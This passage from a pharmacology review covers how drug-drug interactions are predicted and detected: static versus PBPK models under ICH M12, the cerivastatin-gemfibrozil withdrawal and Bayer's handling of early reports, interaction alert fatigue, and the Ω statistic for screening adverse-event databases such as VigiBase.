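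Researchers usually accept a prediction if it lies between half and twice the exposure ratio seen in a trial. This is lenient for weak interactions, since a model that predicts no change passes even if exposure rose 1.9-fold. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling of Rosuvastatin to Predict Transporter-Mediated Drug-Drug Interactions* describes a stricter standard, the Guest criteria, which narrow the accepted range as the interaction gets weaker.

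Three recent evaluations give figures. Nguyen and colleagues tested static models on 18 drugs developed by Boehringer Ingelheim, using 44 trials. *High-performance PBPK model for predicting CYP3A4 induction-mediated drug interactions* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares both kinds of model on 28 approved drugs taken with rifampicin, an antibiotic that strongly induces CYP3A4. *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite* covers cholesterol medicines and a group of liver transporters.

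| Evaluation | What the models predicted | Model | Within twofold | Within the Guest criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | Company's drugs as blockers | Static | 80% | not given |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Company's drugs as inducers | Static | 50% | not given |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Company's drugs as objects | Static | 60% | not given |
| Yang and colleagues | Approved drugs with rifampicin | Static | 14% | 11% |
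| Yang and colleagues | Approved drugs with rifampicin | Physiologically based | 89% | 79% |
| *Coproporphyrin I PBPK model in the open systems pharmacology suite* | Cholesterol medicines with transporter blockers | Physiologically based | 90% | 83% |

The figure for the company's drugs as objects rose to 75% when Nguyen's team allowed for the amount of unchanged drug in volunteers' urine. The blocked enzyme plays no part in clearing drug through the kidneys, so ignoring that route makes fm too high. The transporter model's developers had adjusted its inhibition constants to fit measurements in people, so it is a weaker test of prediction from laboratory data alone.

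The static model's poor result with rifampicin came mostly from overestimating the drug's effects. Rifampicin cut exposure to apremilast, a psoriasis drug, to 28% of normal, while the static model predicted 4% and the physiologically based model 22%. Errors in this direction lead to unnecessary trials or warnings, but they do not hide a danger. *Physiologically Based Pharmacokinetic Modeling to Assess Perpetrator and Victim Cytochrome P450 2C* reports better results for static models of induction. Both kinds of model were accurate for drugs sensitive to CYP3A4, though the physiologically based one did better for the CYP2C enzymes. The 14% probably reflects one static model and its inputs more than the whole approach. *Static versus dynamic model predictions of competitive inhibitory metabolic DDIs* (Tiryannik, Heikkinen and colleagues, 2024) reports that specialists still disagree about whether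 static models can replace the more complex kind in some applications to regulators.

Both of Yang's models wrongly predicted that rifampicin would have no effect on apixaban, a drug that prevents blood clots. In the trial, apixaban's exposure fell by more than half. Rifampicin probably also induces a transporter that pumps apixaban back into the gut, which a model of CYP3A4 alone cannot capture.

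For safety, the most important error is clearing a drug that does interact. Nguyen and colleagues call the rate of this error negligible for the first cut-off, 0.02. They checked it on 16 drug-enzyme pairs, and it wrongly cleared two, which they report as 12%. However, only four of the 16 pairs involved a real interaction, so the cut-off missed half of the real interactions. It also flagged five of the 12 harmless pairs.

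Based on the listed values, both misses seem to involve one experimental drug, BI-18. Its ratio of unbound concentration to Ki works out at about 0.013 for CYP2C9 and 0.006 for CYP2D6, both well below the cut-off. But in 20 volunteers it raised exposure to warfarin, a blood thinner, by 52%, and to dextromethorphan, a cough medicine, by 60%. Both effects would count as weak under M12, which may be why the team was not worried. But a harmful dose of warfarin is not much higher than a useful one, and a 52% increase in exposure could cause bleeding.

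Four real interactions are far too few to estimate how often the cut-off fails. The sample also contains few strong blockers because, as Nguyen's team points out, the most potent ones never reached human trials. The results do show that a drug can pass the cut-off and still interact.

### What the method leaves out

M12 applies only to pharmacokinetic interactions. For pharmacodynamic interactions, researchers have no comparable short list of bodily functions with a standard test and cut-off for each. Peng and colleagues say these interactions need case-by-case evaluation. M12 also leaves out some pharmacokinetic interactions, including those in which one drug changes stomach acidity and so alters how much of another the body absorbs.

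M12 also covers transporters, but the shortcut works less well for them. It has no index drugs for transporters and no strong, moderate or weak classes, because the available test drugs tend to act on several transporters or enzymes at once. If such a drug raises the object drug's level, researchers cannot easily tell which protein was responsible, or which other drugs would do the same. Companies therefore go back to testing selected pairs, chosen largely by which medicines patients are likely to take together. This is a serious gap, since Peng's review attributes more than half of the severe transporter interactions, those that change exposure more than fivefold, to the transporters that carry drugs into the liver.

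Models may narrow the gap. *A 3-step static mechanistic modeling approach* combines several enzymes and transporters in one calculation for apixaban and similar anticoagulants. Its predictions agreed with nine clinical observations, but that is a small number, and all nine concern one family of drugs.

Predictions are also harder when several interactions occur at once. Suppose one enzyme clears half of an object from the body and a second enzyme clears the other half. A precipitant that cuts either enzyme to 1/11 of its normal activity raises exposure 1.8-fold, so each interaction looks weak when the drugs are tested in pairs. But if a patient takes the object with two precipitants, one that inhibits each enzyme, both enzymes fall to 1/11 of normal activity and exposure rises 11-fold.

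BI-10, one of the drugs in Nguyen and colleagues' data, shows a similar effect. CYP2C19 carries out about 90% of its metabolism and CYP3A about 10%. Itraconazole, which blocks CYP3A, raised exposure to BI-10 by only 14%, while fluconazole raised it 31-fold. Blocking CYP2C19 alone could have raised it no more than about tenfold, because CYP3A would still have metabolized the drug. But fluconazole also blocks CYP3A, so it prevented most of the remaining metabolism.

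A genetic variant can have the same effect as a second precipitant. Some people are born without a working form of CYP2D6 or CYP2C19, so a drug that blocks their remaining metabolic route can be far more dangerous for them than for the average volunteer. M12 gives no simple rule for this case and recommends that companies assess it by combining laboratory results, trials and models. The same applies to patients with liver or kidney disease and to drugs that both block and induce an enzyme.

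Correctly predicting how one drug will change another's level does not establish whether the change is harmful. Ketoconazole raised the levels of both terfenadine and loratadine, but only terfenadine endangered the heart. Companies have to study separately how a drug's effects change with its level, and decide how large a change patients can tolerate. They can then recommend a lower dose, a gap between doses of the two drugs, extra blood tests or a ban on the combination. *ICH M12 Drug Interaction Final Guidance* (Reynolds, 2024), a talk by an FDA official, advises companies to consider whether doctors and patients can reasonably follow such instructions.

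## Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil: warnings that did not stop the combination

Cerivastatin was a cholesterol medicine that the German company Bayer sold as Baycol or Lipobay. Taken with gemfibrozil, an older drug for blood fats, it could cause rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle that brings pain and weakness and sometimes leads to kidney failure and death. From December 1999, the US label carried an instruction not to combine the two drugs. Many doctors and patients did not follow it, and some doctors went on prescribing the combination until Bayer withdrew cerivastatin 20 months later.

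Cerivastatin was a statin, one of a class of drugs that block an enzyme the body needs to make cholesterol. Gemfibrozil is a fibrate, a class that mainly lowers triglycerides, another kind of fat in the blood. A patient with high cholesterol and high triglycerides had good reason to take both drugs.

### From launch to withdrawal

The highest dose of cerivastatin that the FDA initially approved, 0.3 mg, lowered cholesterol only about as much as the lowest dose of atorvastatin, a competing statin. Bayer therefore sought approval for higher doses, even as the first reports of muscle damage arrived. *Potential for Conflict of Interest*, by Psaty, Furberg and colleagues (*JAMA*, 2004), gives the fullest account of what followed. It draws partly on internal documents made public during a Texas lawsuit against Bayer.

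| Date | Public events | Inside Bayer |
|---|---|---|
| June 26, 1997 | FDA approves doses of 0.2 and 0.3 mg | |
| February 18, 1998 | US launch | |
| May 28, 1998 | | Seven case reports, six of them in patients also taking gemfibrozil |
| July 1998 | Label adds rhabdomyolysis and says doctors should generally avoid combining statins with fibrates | |
| March 1999 | | Safety summary says most reports involve gemfibrozil |
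| April 1999 | First published case involving both drugs | |
| May 1999 | FDA approves 0.4 mg; label advises against gemfibrozil unless the benefit is likely to outweigh the risk | |
| July–August 1999 | | Trial of 1.6 mg finds signs of severe muscle damage; a committee decides not to publish it |
| December 1999 | Label forbids the combination | Analysis suggests that cerivastatin alone carries ten times the risk of other statins |
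| July 2000 | FDA approves 0.8 mg | |
| April 2001 | Label says to start at 0.4 mg | Committee minutes report that gemfibrozil raises cerivastatin exposure two- to sevenfold |
| August 8, 2001 | Bayer withdraws the drug in the US | |

Two weeks before cerivastatin's withdrawal, Health Canada and Bayer were still reminding doctors not to prescribe the two drugs together, according to CMAJ's *Cerivastatin (Baycol) and gemfibrozil* (2001). Bayer wrote in its letter to doctors, *Market withdrawal of Baycol (cerivastatin)* (2001), that the combined prescriptions had continued "despite communications by Bayer against this practice". Bayer also mentioned a higher rate of reports among people taking 0.8 mg of cerivastatin alone.

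Bayer at first kept selling cerivastatin in Japan because gemfibrozil was not available there (Philstar's *Bayer withdrawing drug from market* (2001)). Continuing sales there made sense only if the danger came almost entirely from the combination.

### Deaths with and without gemfibrozil

The FDA had by then received reports of 31 people in the United States who died of rhabdomyolysis while taking cerivastatin. Twelve of them were also taking gemfibrozil, according to Kobuchi, Sugiyama and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mining of the FDA Adverse Event Reporting System and Animal Experiments*. Three FDA scientists, Staffa, Chang and Green (2002), in *Cerivastatin and Reports of Fatal Rhabdomyolysis*, compared the deaths with the number of prescriptions for each statin. Psaty's team reprinted their figures:

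| Statin | Reported deaths | Prescriptions (millions) | Deaths per million prescriptions | Cerivastatin's rate compared with this one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cerivastatin | 31 | 9.8 | 3.16 | |
| Lovastatin | 19 | 99.2 | 0.19 | 16 times |
| Simvastatin | 14 | 116.1 | 0.12 | 26 times |
| Atorvastatin | 6 | 140.4 | 0.04 | 74 times |
| Pravastatin | 3 | 81.4 | 0.04 | 86 times |
| Fluvastatin | 0 | 37.4 | 0 | no ratio possible |
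| All except cerivastatin | 42 | 474.5 | 0.09 | 36 times |

Later papers often quote 16 to 86 times, a range that comes from comparing cerivastatin with each competitor separately. The higher multiples are imprecise because they rest on few deaths. Pravastatin had three, and the 95% confidence interval for its comparison runs from 27 to 438. Psaty and colleagues accept that uneven reporting could explain a two- or threefold difference, but not one this large.

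The other 19 people who died were not taking gemfibrozil, at least according to the reports. Even after the FDA scientists excluded everyone who took it, the death rate for cerivastatin was 10 to 50 times the rates for the other statins. Cerivastatin would therefore have been far more dangerous than its competitors even if everyone had followed the warning.

Health insurance records, which don't depend on doctors' reports, also support this conclusion. David Graham of the FDA led *Incidence of hospitalized rhabdomyolysis in patients treated with lipid-lowering drugs* (2004), which followed more than 250,000 patients in 11 US health plans. The rates below are hospitalized cases per 10,000 person-years, where one person-year is one person taking the treatment for one year.

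| Treatment | Cases per 10,000 person-years |
|---|---|
| Atorvastatin, pravastatin or simvastatin alone | 0.44 |
| One of those three with a fibrate | 5.98 |
| Cerivastatin alone | 5.34 |
| Cerivastatin with a fibrate | 1,035 |

By these figures, cerivastatin alone was about as risky as another statin taken with a fibrate. Adding a fibrate to cerivastatin multiplied the risk by almost 200, to about one case a year for every ten patients. The study found only 24 cases in total, so the rate for cerivastatin with a fibrate could plausibly be anywhere from 389 to 2,117. Even the lowest rate in that range is about 70 times the rate for cerivastatin alone.

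### What Bayer knew

Bayer had received its first seven reports within 100 days of cerivastatin's US launch. One concerned a 74-year-old woman in Mississippi whose muscles broke down and whose kidneys failed after 15 days on the drug. She was also taking gemfibrozil, as were four of the other five US patients and the one patient from abroad.

Psaty's team estimated how likely this was to be a coincidence. If 1.5% of cerivastatin users also took gemfibrozil, and the combination was no more dangerous than cerivastatin alone, the chance of finding it in five of six patients was about 1 in 220 million. Doctors may have been more likely to report a case when they suspected an interaction. Even if they were ten times as likely to report cases involving gemfibrozil, the chance would be only about 1 in 5,000.

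Psaty and colleagues argue that Bayer could have tested the suspicion within weeks by giving both drugs to a few volunteers for three days. A year after the first reports, Bayer still stated on the label that the potential for a significant interaction "has not been assessed". The company's safety committee recommended a study in December 1999. The result appeared in the committee's minutes 16 months later, but Bayer never published it.

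Bayer's scientists analysed the FDA's reports through May 2000 and counted 66 confirmed US cases in people taking cerivastatin with gemfibrozil, and one in people taking atorvastatin with gemfibrozil. Relative to all prescriptions for each statin, the rate for cerivastatin was 855 times the rate for atorvastatin. That multiple is very uncertain because it rests on a single atorvastatin case, and it also depends on how often doctors added gemfibrozil to each statin. The comparison of the two statins taken alone was firmer, with 25 cases for cerivastatin and 16 for atorvastatin. Because doctors prescribed atorvastatin far more often, cerivastatin's rate was 20 times as high. Psaty and colleagues found no sign that Bayer had shared this analysis with doctors, patients or regulators.

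*JAMA* took the unusual step of inviting Bayer to reply, according to an editorial by Fontanarosa, Rennie and DeAngelis, in *Postmarketing Surveillance*. Joseph Piorkowski, a doctor and lawyer who represented the company, described the article as "a disputed position taken in ongoing litigation". Its authors had been expert witnesses for people suing Bayer. Piorkowski made several points in the company's defence:

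- Muscle damage was a known risk of all statins, and the FDA's surveillance had worked, according to a Los Angeles Times report that CBG Network's *Bayer Held Back on Drug Dangers* (2004) reproduces.
- Bayer had sent the FDA everything the rules required, and it had warned against the combination in 1999. The best analysis available at the time, an unpublished company study, suggested that only people taking both drugs were in danger (Harder, in *Dangerous Practices*).
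- Bayer could not rely on reports about other companies' drugs to compare cerivastatin with its competitors.

Bayer also said the article contained nothing new and that an FDA audit had found no deficiencies in its monitoring, according to KFF Health News' *FDA Responds to JAMA Studies on Cholesterol Drug Baycol, Reviews Records*. By late 2004 the company had paid $1.1 billion to settle cases, without admitting liability.

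Part of this defence is compatible with the criticism, since Bayer may have forwarded every case report and still kept its own analysis of them private. The point about competitors' drugs is weaker, because Bayer's scientists had made that comparison. Psaty's team considered the unpublished study nearly useless because it counted milder muscle disease instead of rhabdomyolysis and included too few patients to show a difference between statins. However, the team had only the documents shown in court, which may give an incomplete picture of what the company did.

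The FDA received reports on all the statins and could have compared them earlier. But although Congress let it charge companies for reviewing new drugs, it could not spend those fees on monitoring drugs already on sale. US health officials acted quickly in a vaccine case from the same period. In 1999, after 15 reports of bowel obstruction in infants given a rotavirus vaccine, they recommended postponing its use, and the manufacturer stopped selling it. A larger study later confirmed the danger. Psaty's team and the editors of *JAMA* both wanted an independent body to make such judgements, because a company that assesses reports about its own product has money at stake. Brian Strom, an epidemiologist and expert witness for the defence, thought the system had worked well for cerivastatin but agreed that companies had a conflict of interest.

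### How gemfibrozil raises cerivastatin levels

A transporter called OATP1B1 carries cerivastatin from the blood into liver cells, where two enzymes, CYP2C8 and CYP3A4, break it down. Gemfibrozil slows the transporter and blocks CYP2C8, so the liver takes in less cerivastatin and breaks down less of what it takes in. As a result, more of the drug stays in the blood and reaches the muscles.

Much of this blocking comes from gemfibrozil glucuronide, which the liver makes by attaching a sugar-like molecule to gemfibrozil so that it is easier to excrete. The glucuronide permanently disables CYP2C8 and also slows the transporter. Researchers established this only in the years after the withdrawal.

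Standard enzyme tests could easily miss the effect because they mix the enzyme with the drug itself. Unless the mixture also produces the glucuronide, gemfibrozil appears to block CYP2C8 much less than it does in a patient. Cerivastatin also looked safer than it was because two enzymes break it down. A drug that blocked CYP3A4, the enzyme involved in terfenadine's interactions, would leave CYP2C8 working.

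A trial in people would have exposed the danger even if no one had known about the glucuronide. Backman and colleagues published such a trial in December 2002, more than a year after the withdrawal. Ten people took 600 mg of gemfibrozil twice a day for three days and, on another occasion, a placebo on the same schedule. On the third day each time, they also took a single 0.3 mg dose of cerivastatin. Their exposure to cerivastatin averaged about 5.6 times as high with gemfibrozil as with the placebo, and in one person it was almost ten times as high. Psaty and colleagues describe the average as an increase of 559%, which would mean 6.6 times, but they also equate the 0.3 mg dose taken with gemfibrozil to 1.7 mg, which matches 5.6 times.

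If gemfibrozil blocked only one enzyme, that enzyme would have to handle at least 82% of cerivastatin's elimination (1 − 1/5.6) for exposure to rise 5.6-fold. CYP2C8 and CYP3A4 both metabolize cerivastatin, so the blocked transporter probably accounts for part of the rise.

The equivalent dose of 1.7 mg is also close to the 1.6 mg Bayer had tested in its unpublished trial. About 12% of participants in that trial had severe rises in creatine kinase, a substance that leaks from damaged muscle, and some had symptoms. Company scientists concluded that they could not acceptably study such a dose in a broad population. By the summer of 1999, Bayer had both evidence that this much cerivastatin was dangerous and dozens of reports of muscle breakdown in people taking it with gemfibrozil. It had not yet measured how much gemfibrozil raised the level of cerivastatin, a measurement that would have connected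 the two findings.

Some patients were vulnerable even without a second drug. *Statin-Related Myotoxicity* (Turner and Pirmohamed, 2019) describes a common genetic variant that makes the OATP1B1 transporter less effective and has been linked to past cases of rhabdomyolysis with cerivastatin. One genetic study of muscle disease, mostly in users of simvastatin or cerivastatin, found a clear link to the variant only among patients who were not taking a fibrate. A fibrate that blocks the transporter may have such a large effect that the inherited difference becomes hard to detect.

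Higher blood levels may not be the whole explanation. Fibrates can damage muscle on their own, which would add a pharmacodynamic effect. Kobuchi and colleagues found more than twice as much gemfibrozil in the muscles of rats given both drugs as in those of rats given gemfibrozil alone. However, the rats given both showed no more signs of muscle damage than rats given one, so the importance of this finding is unclear.

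### What the warnings achieved

If the December 1999 warning had worked, gemfibrozil should have appeared in a smaller share of new rhabdomyolysis cases. Psaty and colleagues give the confirmed cases among people taking cerivastatin:

| Period | Confirmed cases | Also taking gemfibrozil |
|---|---|---|
| March–August 1999 | 32 | 20 (63%) |
| September 1999–February 2000 | 130 | 91 (70%) |
| March–July 2000 | 55 | 34 (62%) |

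If doctors had halved their use of the combination and changed nothing else, the share would have fallen from 63% to about 45%, but it barely changed. With only 55 cases in the last period, a modest improvement could have gone unnoticed, and the warning letter may have prompted doctors to report cases involving gemfibrozil. Still, the figures don't show a large effect.

Schiff and colleagues measured this more directly by searching a public hospital system's pharmacy records for the year before the withdrawal, when the ban on the combination was already in force. Of 10,780 patients who received cerivastatin, 211 (2%) also received gemfibrozil, and for 67 the two prescriptions overlapped. The researchers interviewed 47 patients and found that 35 had been taking both drugs.

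Two weeks after cerivastatin left the market, 18 of those 35 patients were still taking both drugs. Only seven of the patients interviewed had heard of the withdrawal. Nineteen had muscle symptoms, which were severe in nine, though some aches would be likely in any group of statin users. Wolfe (2002), in *Op-Ed in Pharmacoepidemiology and Drug Safety on Drug Safety Withdrawals*, praised Schiff's team for contacting the patients at greatest risk, who still had pills at home. The company had sent its letters to health professionals.

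A share of users as small as two per cent can account for much of the harm. Fibrates appeared in 200 of the 387 cerivastatin cases that the FDA received between October 1997 and December 2000. Strom told Harder that cerivastatin would probably still be on the market if Bayer had stopped its use with fibrates. The 19 deaths without gemfibrozil make that doubtful. Other statins were also available, and several had reduced heart disease in long trials, while cerivastatin had no such evidence.

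### Interaction alerts

A label warning works only if the doctor remembers it, so hospitals and pharmacies also use software that checks each new prescription against the patient's other medicines. The software looks up each pair in a database of known interactions and displays an alert if it finds a match, often with a severity grade. The doctor can then cancel or change the prescription, or override the alert.

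Clinicians override most interaction alerts, often for good reasons. The patient may have taken the two drugs together for years, or the doctor may already plan to lower the dose or order blood tests. Spanakis, De Pauw and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the loop*, point out that an interaction can be irrelevant for one patient and serious for another, for example because they inherited different enzymes. Most checking software applies fixed rules to pairs of drugs and takes little account of age, kidney function or other illnesses, so it produces many alerts that don't matter for the particular patient. After enough of these, doctors may dismiss alerts without reading them, which is called alert fatigue.

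Graham's figures show how a broad rule can lead doctors to override warnings. A rule against combining any statin with any fibrate would give the same warning for cerivastatin, where about one patient in ten developed rhabdomyolysis each year, as for the three safer statins, where about one in 1,700 did. A doctor who overrode the warning for patients on the safer statins would almost never see any harm, and might then override it for cerivastatin as well.

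The override rate alone is therefore a poor measure of safety. Suppose a clinic sees 100 of these alerts and five involve cerivastatin. A doctor who overrides 95 may have cancelled the five cerivastatin prescriptions, or may have let them through and cancelled five fairly safe ones. To judge the alerts, the clinic needs to know which ones doctors overrode and what happened to the patients.

One remedy is to interrupt doctors only for the most dangerous pairs and show other warnings less prominently, but this requires knowing which pairs are most dangerous. In 1999 the evidence that cerivastatin was much worse than other statins was largely in Bayer's unpublished files, so a database built on public information could not have ranked its combination with gemfibrozil correctly. Showing fewer alerts can also hide danger that builds up from several moderate interactions, which Spanakis and colleagues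 say current software already tends to miss. Making an alert impossible to override would stop more prescriptions, including some for patients who urgently need both drugs. Alerts also do not reach patients who already have both drugs at home.

Spanakis and colleagues propose that software should learn from doctors' responses to its warnings. It would treat an override as information about the patient and use it, along with data on patient outcomes, to adjust later warnings. They have not tested this framework in practice. Such a system would have difficulty learning from rare or delayed harm. Even with cerivastatin and a fibrate, about nine patients in ten would have gone a year without rhabdomyolysis, so most decisions to override the alert would have looked correct.

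## Screening report databases for dangerous drug pairs

Warning labels and interaction alerts cover only drug pairs already known to be dangerous. To find others, analysts search databases of spontaneous reports for pairs that appear with a particular harm more often than expected from each drug's own record. The World Health Organization's database, VigiBase, holds more than 35 million reports, according to *Peripheral Neuropathy Associated With Proteasome Inhibitors and Immunomodulatory Drugs*.

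Norén, Sundberg and colleagues (2007) proposed Ω (omega), a widely used measure for this search, in *A statistical methodology for drug–drug interaction surveillance*. Ω compares the number of reports that name both drugs and the harm with the number expected if the drugs did not interact.

### Sorting the reports into four groups

The analyst chooses two drugs and one harm, then sorts every report in the database by whether it lists neither drug, only the first, only the second, or both. Doctors can mark two drugs on a report as having interacted, but they often record both as separate suspects or suspect only one. Norén's team therefore counted every report that listed both drugs, whatever the doctor suspected.

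Gosho, Ohigashi and Maruo (2018), in *SignalDetDDI*, give an example from US reports for 2017. It involves the diabetes drugs sitagliptin and nateglinide, and the harm is hypoglycaemia (low blood sugar).

| Drugs named | Reports of hypoglycaemia | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3,005 | 1,363,169 | 0.22% |
| Sitagliptin only | 105 | 6,782 | 1.55% |
| Nateglinide only | 0 | 168 | 0% |
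| Both | 5 | 26 | 19.2% |

The next step is to work out what the last row would look like without an interaction. Norén's team assumed that each drug then adds its own risk to the background risk, the risk that people face without either drug. The database does not count users, so reports of other harms serve as a substitute. If neither drug changes how often people report other harms, the number of hypoglycaemia reports for each report of something else is proportional to the risk of hypoglycaemia. Statisticians call this ratio the odds, and analysts add the odds instead of the risks:

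expected odds = larger of (A, N) + larger of (B, N) − N

- **N** is the odds of the harm in reports that name neither drug.
- **A** is the odds in reports that name only the first drug.
- **B** is the odds in reports that name only the second drug.

The formula subtracts N because A and B both include the background risk, which would otherwise be counted twice. If a drug's own odds are lower than N, the formula uses N instead, so the drug counts as harmless rather than protective. This applies to nateglinide, which had no mentions of hypoglycaemia in its 168 reports. At the background rate, fewer than one would be expected, so the zero is weak evidence that the drug protects against hypoglycaemia.

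Two more steps turn the odds into a number of reports:

expected share = expected odds / (1 + expected odds)

expected reports = expected share × all reports naming both drugs

For sitagliptin and nateglinide, N is 0.0022, A is 0.0157 and B is 0. The expected odds are 0.0157 + 0.0022 − 0.0022, or 0.0157, equivalent to a share of 1.55%. The expected number of hypoglycaemia reports among 26 reports is therefore 0.40, but the database held five.

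### From the two counts to a signal

Ω is the logarithm, to base 2, of the observed count divided by the expected count, after adding a half to each:

Ω = log2((observed + 0.5) / (expected + 0.5))

Ω is 0 when the two counts are equal and rises by 1 each time their ratio doubles. For the diabetes drugs, Ω is log2(5.5/0.90), or 2.6.

A small observed count could be high by chance, so analysts also calculate the lower limit of a 95% confidence interval:

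lower limit = Ω − 1.96 / (ln 2 × √observed)

The subtracted amount shrinks as the observed count grows. A pair is a signal if the lower limit is above zero. The limit for the diabetes drugs is 1.34, so this pair is a signal. Gosho's team offered this only as an illustration, and another of their results is a reason for caution. Repaglinide works in the same way as nateglinide, but its reports with sitagliptin included one case of hypoglycaemia, whereas the formula predicted 8.5.

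Two pairs can have the same Ω and still differ in whether they pass:

| Observed | Expected | Observed ÷ expected | Ω | Lower limit | Signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2.1 | 2.9 | 1.32 | 0.17 | Yes |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 1.32 | −0.68 | No |

A drug pair with two reports when 0.5 were expected has a higher ratio of observed to expected reports than a pair with six when 2.1 were expected, but the evidence for an interaction is weaker. Chance alone would produce two or more reports about 9% of the time for the first pair, but six or more only about 2% of the time for the second.

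The first pair passes narrowly, and only because this formula approximates the limit. Norén's team also derived an exact limit and used it for their own results. For 6 reports against 2.1 expected, the exact limit is about −0.05, so neither pair is a signal by that standard.

### Why the formula adds a half

Most pairs of drugs rarely appear together, so their expected counts are close to zero and a single coincidental report can produce a very large ratio of observed to expected reports. One report when 0.01 are expected gives a ratio of 100. Adding 0.5 to both numbers lowers the ratio to 1.5/0.51, or about 2.9. Statisticians call this shrinkage, because it pulls an estimate towards "no interaction" when there is little data. It hardly affects large counts: for 600 reports when 210 are expected, the ratio is about 2.9 either way.

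The value of one half is based on experience. Norén's team found that in VigiBase it was just enough to stop one or two reports from becoming a signal when the exact limit is used. With the simpler formula, two reports can still become a signal if the expected count is close enough to zero.

In *Verification of the "Upward Variation in the Reporting Odds Ratio Scores"*, Noguchi, Yoshizawa and colleagues (2021) calculated an ordinary odds ratio, without shrinkage, for each of 3,924 drug pairs in Japanese reports of Stevens–Johnson syndrome, a severe skin reaction. Among pairs with fewer than ten reports, many ratios exceeded 50 and the highest exceeded 700. A rule that flagged a pair whenever its ratio was above that of either drug alone, and clearly above 1, produced 2,112 signals, compared with 712 for Ω.

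A method that produces fewer signals is not necessarily more accurate. Noguchi's team could not tell whether the simple rule found too many or Ω too few, because nobody has a list of the undiscovered interactions. An earlier paper, *Improved Detection Criteria for Detecting Drug-Drug Interaction Signals* (Noguchi, Aoyama and colleagues, 2020), compared Ω and two rivals using the results of three other statistical methods as the right answers. For pairs with at least three reports, Ω matched those answers 88% of the time, and the rivals 82% and 75%. Some agreement was inevitable, because one of the three methods uses the same expected count as Ω.

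Known interactions provide a more independent test of a screening method, and *A reference set of clinically relevant adverse drug-drug interactions* is a public list made for this purpose. But doctors may report well-known interactions differently from unsuspected ones, so a method that detects the known ones may still miss the others.

### How many reports it takes

In a simulation, researchers know which drug pairs interact because they choose them. Jung and Jung (2024), in *A simulation-based comparison of drug-drug interaction signal detection methods*, created artificial databases with 10,000 reports naming both drugs, 100,000 naming each drug without the other and 10 million naming neither. They repeated the simulation 3,000 times for each setting.

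In one scenario neither drug caused the harm alone, but together they made it five times as common in the reports. Jung and Jung varied how common it was to begin with and measured sensitivity, the share of repetitions in which Ω detected the interaction:

| Share naming the harm, without the pair | Share naming the harm, with both drugs | Average reports of the harm with both drugs | Sensitivity |
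|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 0.005% | 1.5 | 9% |
| 0.01% | 0.05% | 6 | 58% |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 51 | 100% |

The interaction was equally strong in all three rows. Ω never missed it with about 50 reports, but missed it about 40% of the time with six and almost always with one or two.

These results somewhat overstate how well rare harms can be detected. Jung and Jung added one report of the harm to the combined group in every repetition so the count would never be zero. In the first row, 10,000 reports at 0.005% would produce only half a report on average, and the added report raised that to 1.5. Without it, about 61% of the repetitions would have contained no report of the harm with both drugs, and so nothing to detect.

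The figure of 10,000 reports naming both drugs is also generous, as Jung and Jung acknowledge. At the end of 2004, VigiBase held only 1,431 reports naming both cerivastatin and gemfibrozil, a pair that was already notorious. For less common pairs, one country's reports may not be enough. *Haemorrhagic event reporting with concomitant gemcitabine and warfarin* gives this as its reason for using VigiBase to study gemcitabine, a cancer drug, taken with warfarin, a blood thinner.

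The simulation also showed that Ω is conservative. In the middle row, the true expected count was 1 (10,000 × 0.01%), but the average estimate was 2.1. Part of the excess comes from the rule that replaces low odds with the background, which limits how far random error can lower a drug's odds but not how far it can raise them.

A measure based on the chi-squared test, which compares the same observed and expected counts differently, found the interaction in 20.5% of repetitions in the first row, more than twice as often as Ω. The two measures performed almost equally in the other rows. Jung and Jung recommend using several methods together.

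### Adding risks or multiplying them

Ω depends on the assumption that the risks of two drugs add up when the drugs do not interact. Many other methods assume that the risks multiply. Norén's team give an example in which the two assumptions lead to opposite conclusions:

| Drugs taken | Risk of harm |
|---|---|
| Neither | 1% |
| First only | 3% |
| Second only | 5% |
| Both | 10% |

On the additive baseline, the first drug adds two percentage points and the second adds four, so the expected risk with both is 7%. The actual risk is 10%, which suggests that the drugs make each other more dangerous. On the multiplicative baseline, the first drug triples the risk and the second multiplies it by five, so the expected risk is 15%. The actual risk is lower than that, as if the drugs partly protected against each other.

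Norén's team chose the additive baseline because it shows how many extra patients the combination harms. If ten of every 100 people who take both drugs suffer the harm, and the drugs' separate effects would account for only seven, the combination harms three more. A warning against the combination might protect those three people, and they matter just as much if a multiplicative model would predict the combined risk.

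Whether a method adds or multiplies odds can determine whether it detects a dangerous pair. Cerivastatin and gemfibrozil are one of the best-documented such pairs in medicine. Rhabdomyolysis appeared in 0.1% of VigiBase reports that named neither drug, 4% of those with gemfibrozil only, 25% of those with cerivastatin only and 76% of those with both. Adding the odds gives an expected share of 27%, far below 76%, and Ω is 1.47 with a lower limit of 1.38. Multiplying them gives an expected share of about 94%, above the observed 76%, so logistic regression, a standard technique that multiplies odds, found a negative interaction.

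The multiplicative baseline fails here because the harm is rare without the drugs. Gemfibrozil's 4% is about 40 times the background rate and cerivastatin's 25% is about 260 times. Multiplying these factors predicts a rate so high that the observed rate has almost no room to exceed it. Incomplete reports make this worse. If a doctor forgets to mention cerivastatin, the case counts against gemfibrozil alone and raises its factor further.

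Norén's team tested Ω on five suspected or established interactions, including terfenadine with ketoconazole, and it was positive for all five. Logistic regression missed two, but the team had picked those two after an older multiplicative method missed them, so the test was not neutral.

The choice of baseline also explains the worst false positive rate in Jung and Jung's simulation. Ω flagged 18.8% of repetitions in one scenario where the risks of two non-interacting drugs multiplied, compared with at most 5.5% when the risks added up. In that scenario, the harm appeared in about 0.019% of reports with neither drug, 0.03% with the first, 0.05% with the second and 0.08% with both. The last figure is what multiplication predicts, so Jung and Jung counted every signal as false. Addition predicts only 0.061%, so under the additive definition Ω had found a real, though small, interaction.

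The methods disagreed in the opposite direction in another scenario, where the four shares were 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.4% and 0.8%. These shares again fit multiplication exactly, but Jung and Jung counted this scenario as a true interaction because they used the additive definition. Ω detected the interaction in every repetition, while the multiplicative model detected it in 2.7% of them. An error rate for one of these methods therefore means little unless the reader knows which definition of "no interaction" the researchers used.

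### A search of the whole database

Norén's team also ran Ω on all of VigiBase, which then held about 3.2 million reports. They first removed reports that looked like duplicates. The search returned 14,927 signals, each consisting of two drugs and one harm. At an hour per signal, one full-time reviewer would need more than seven years to check them.

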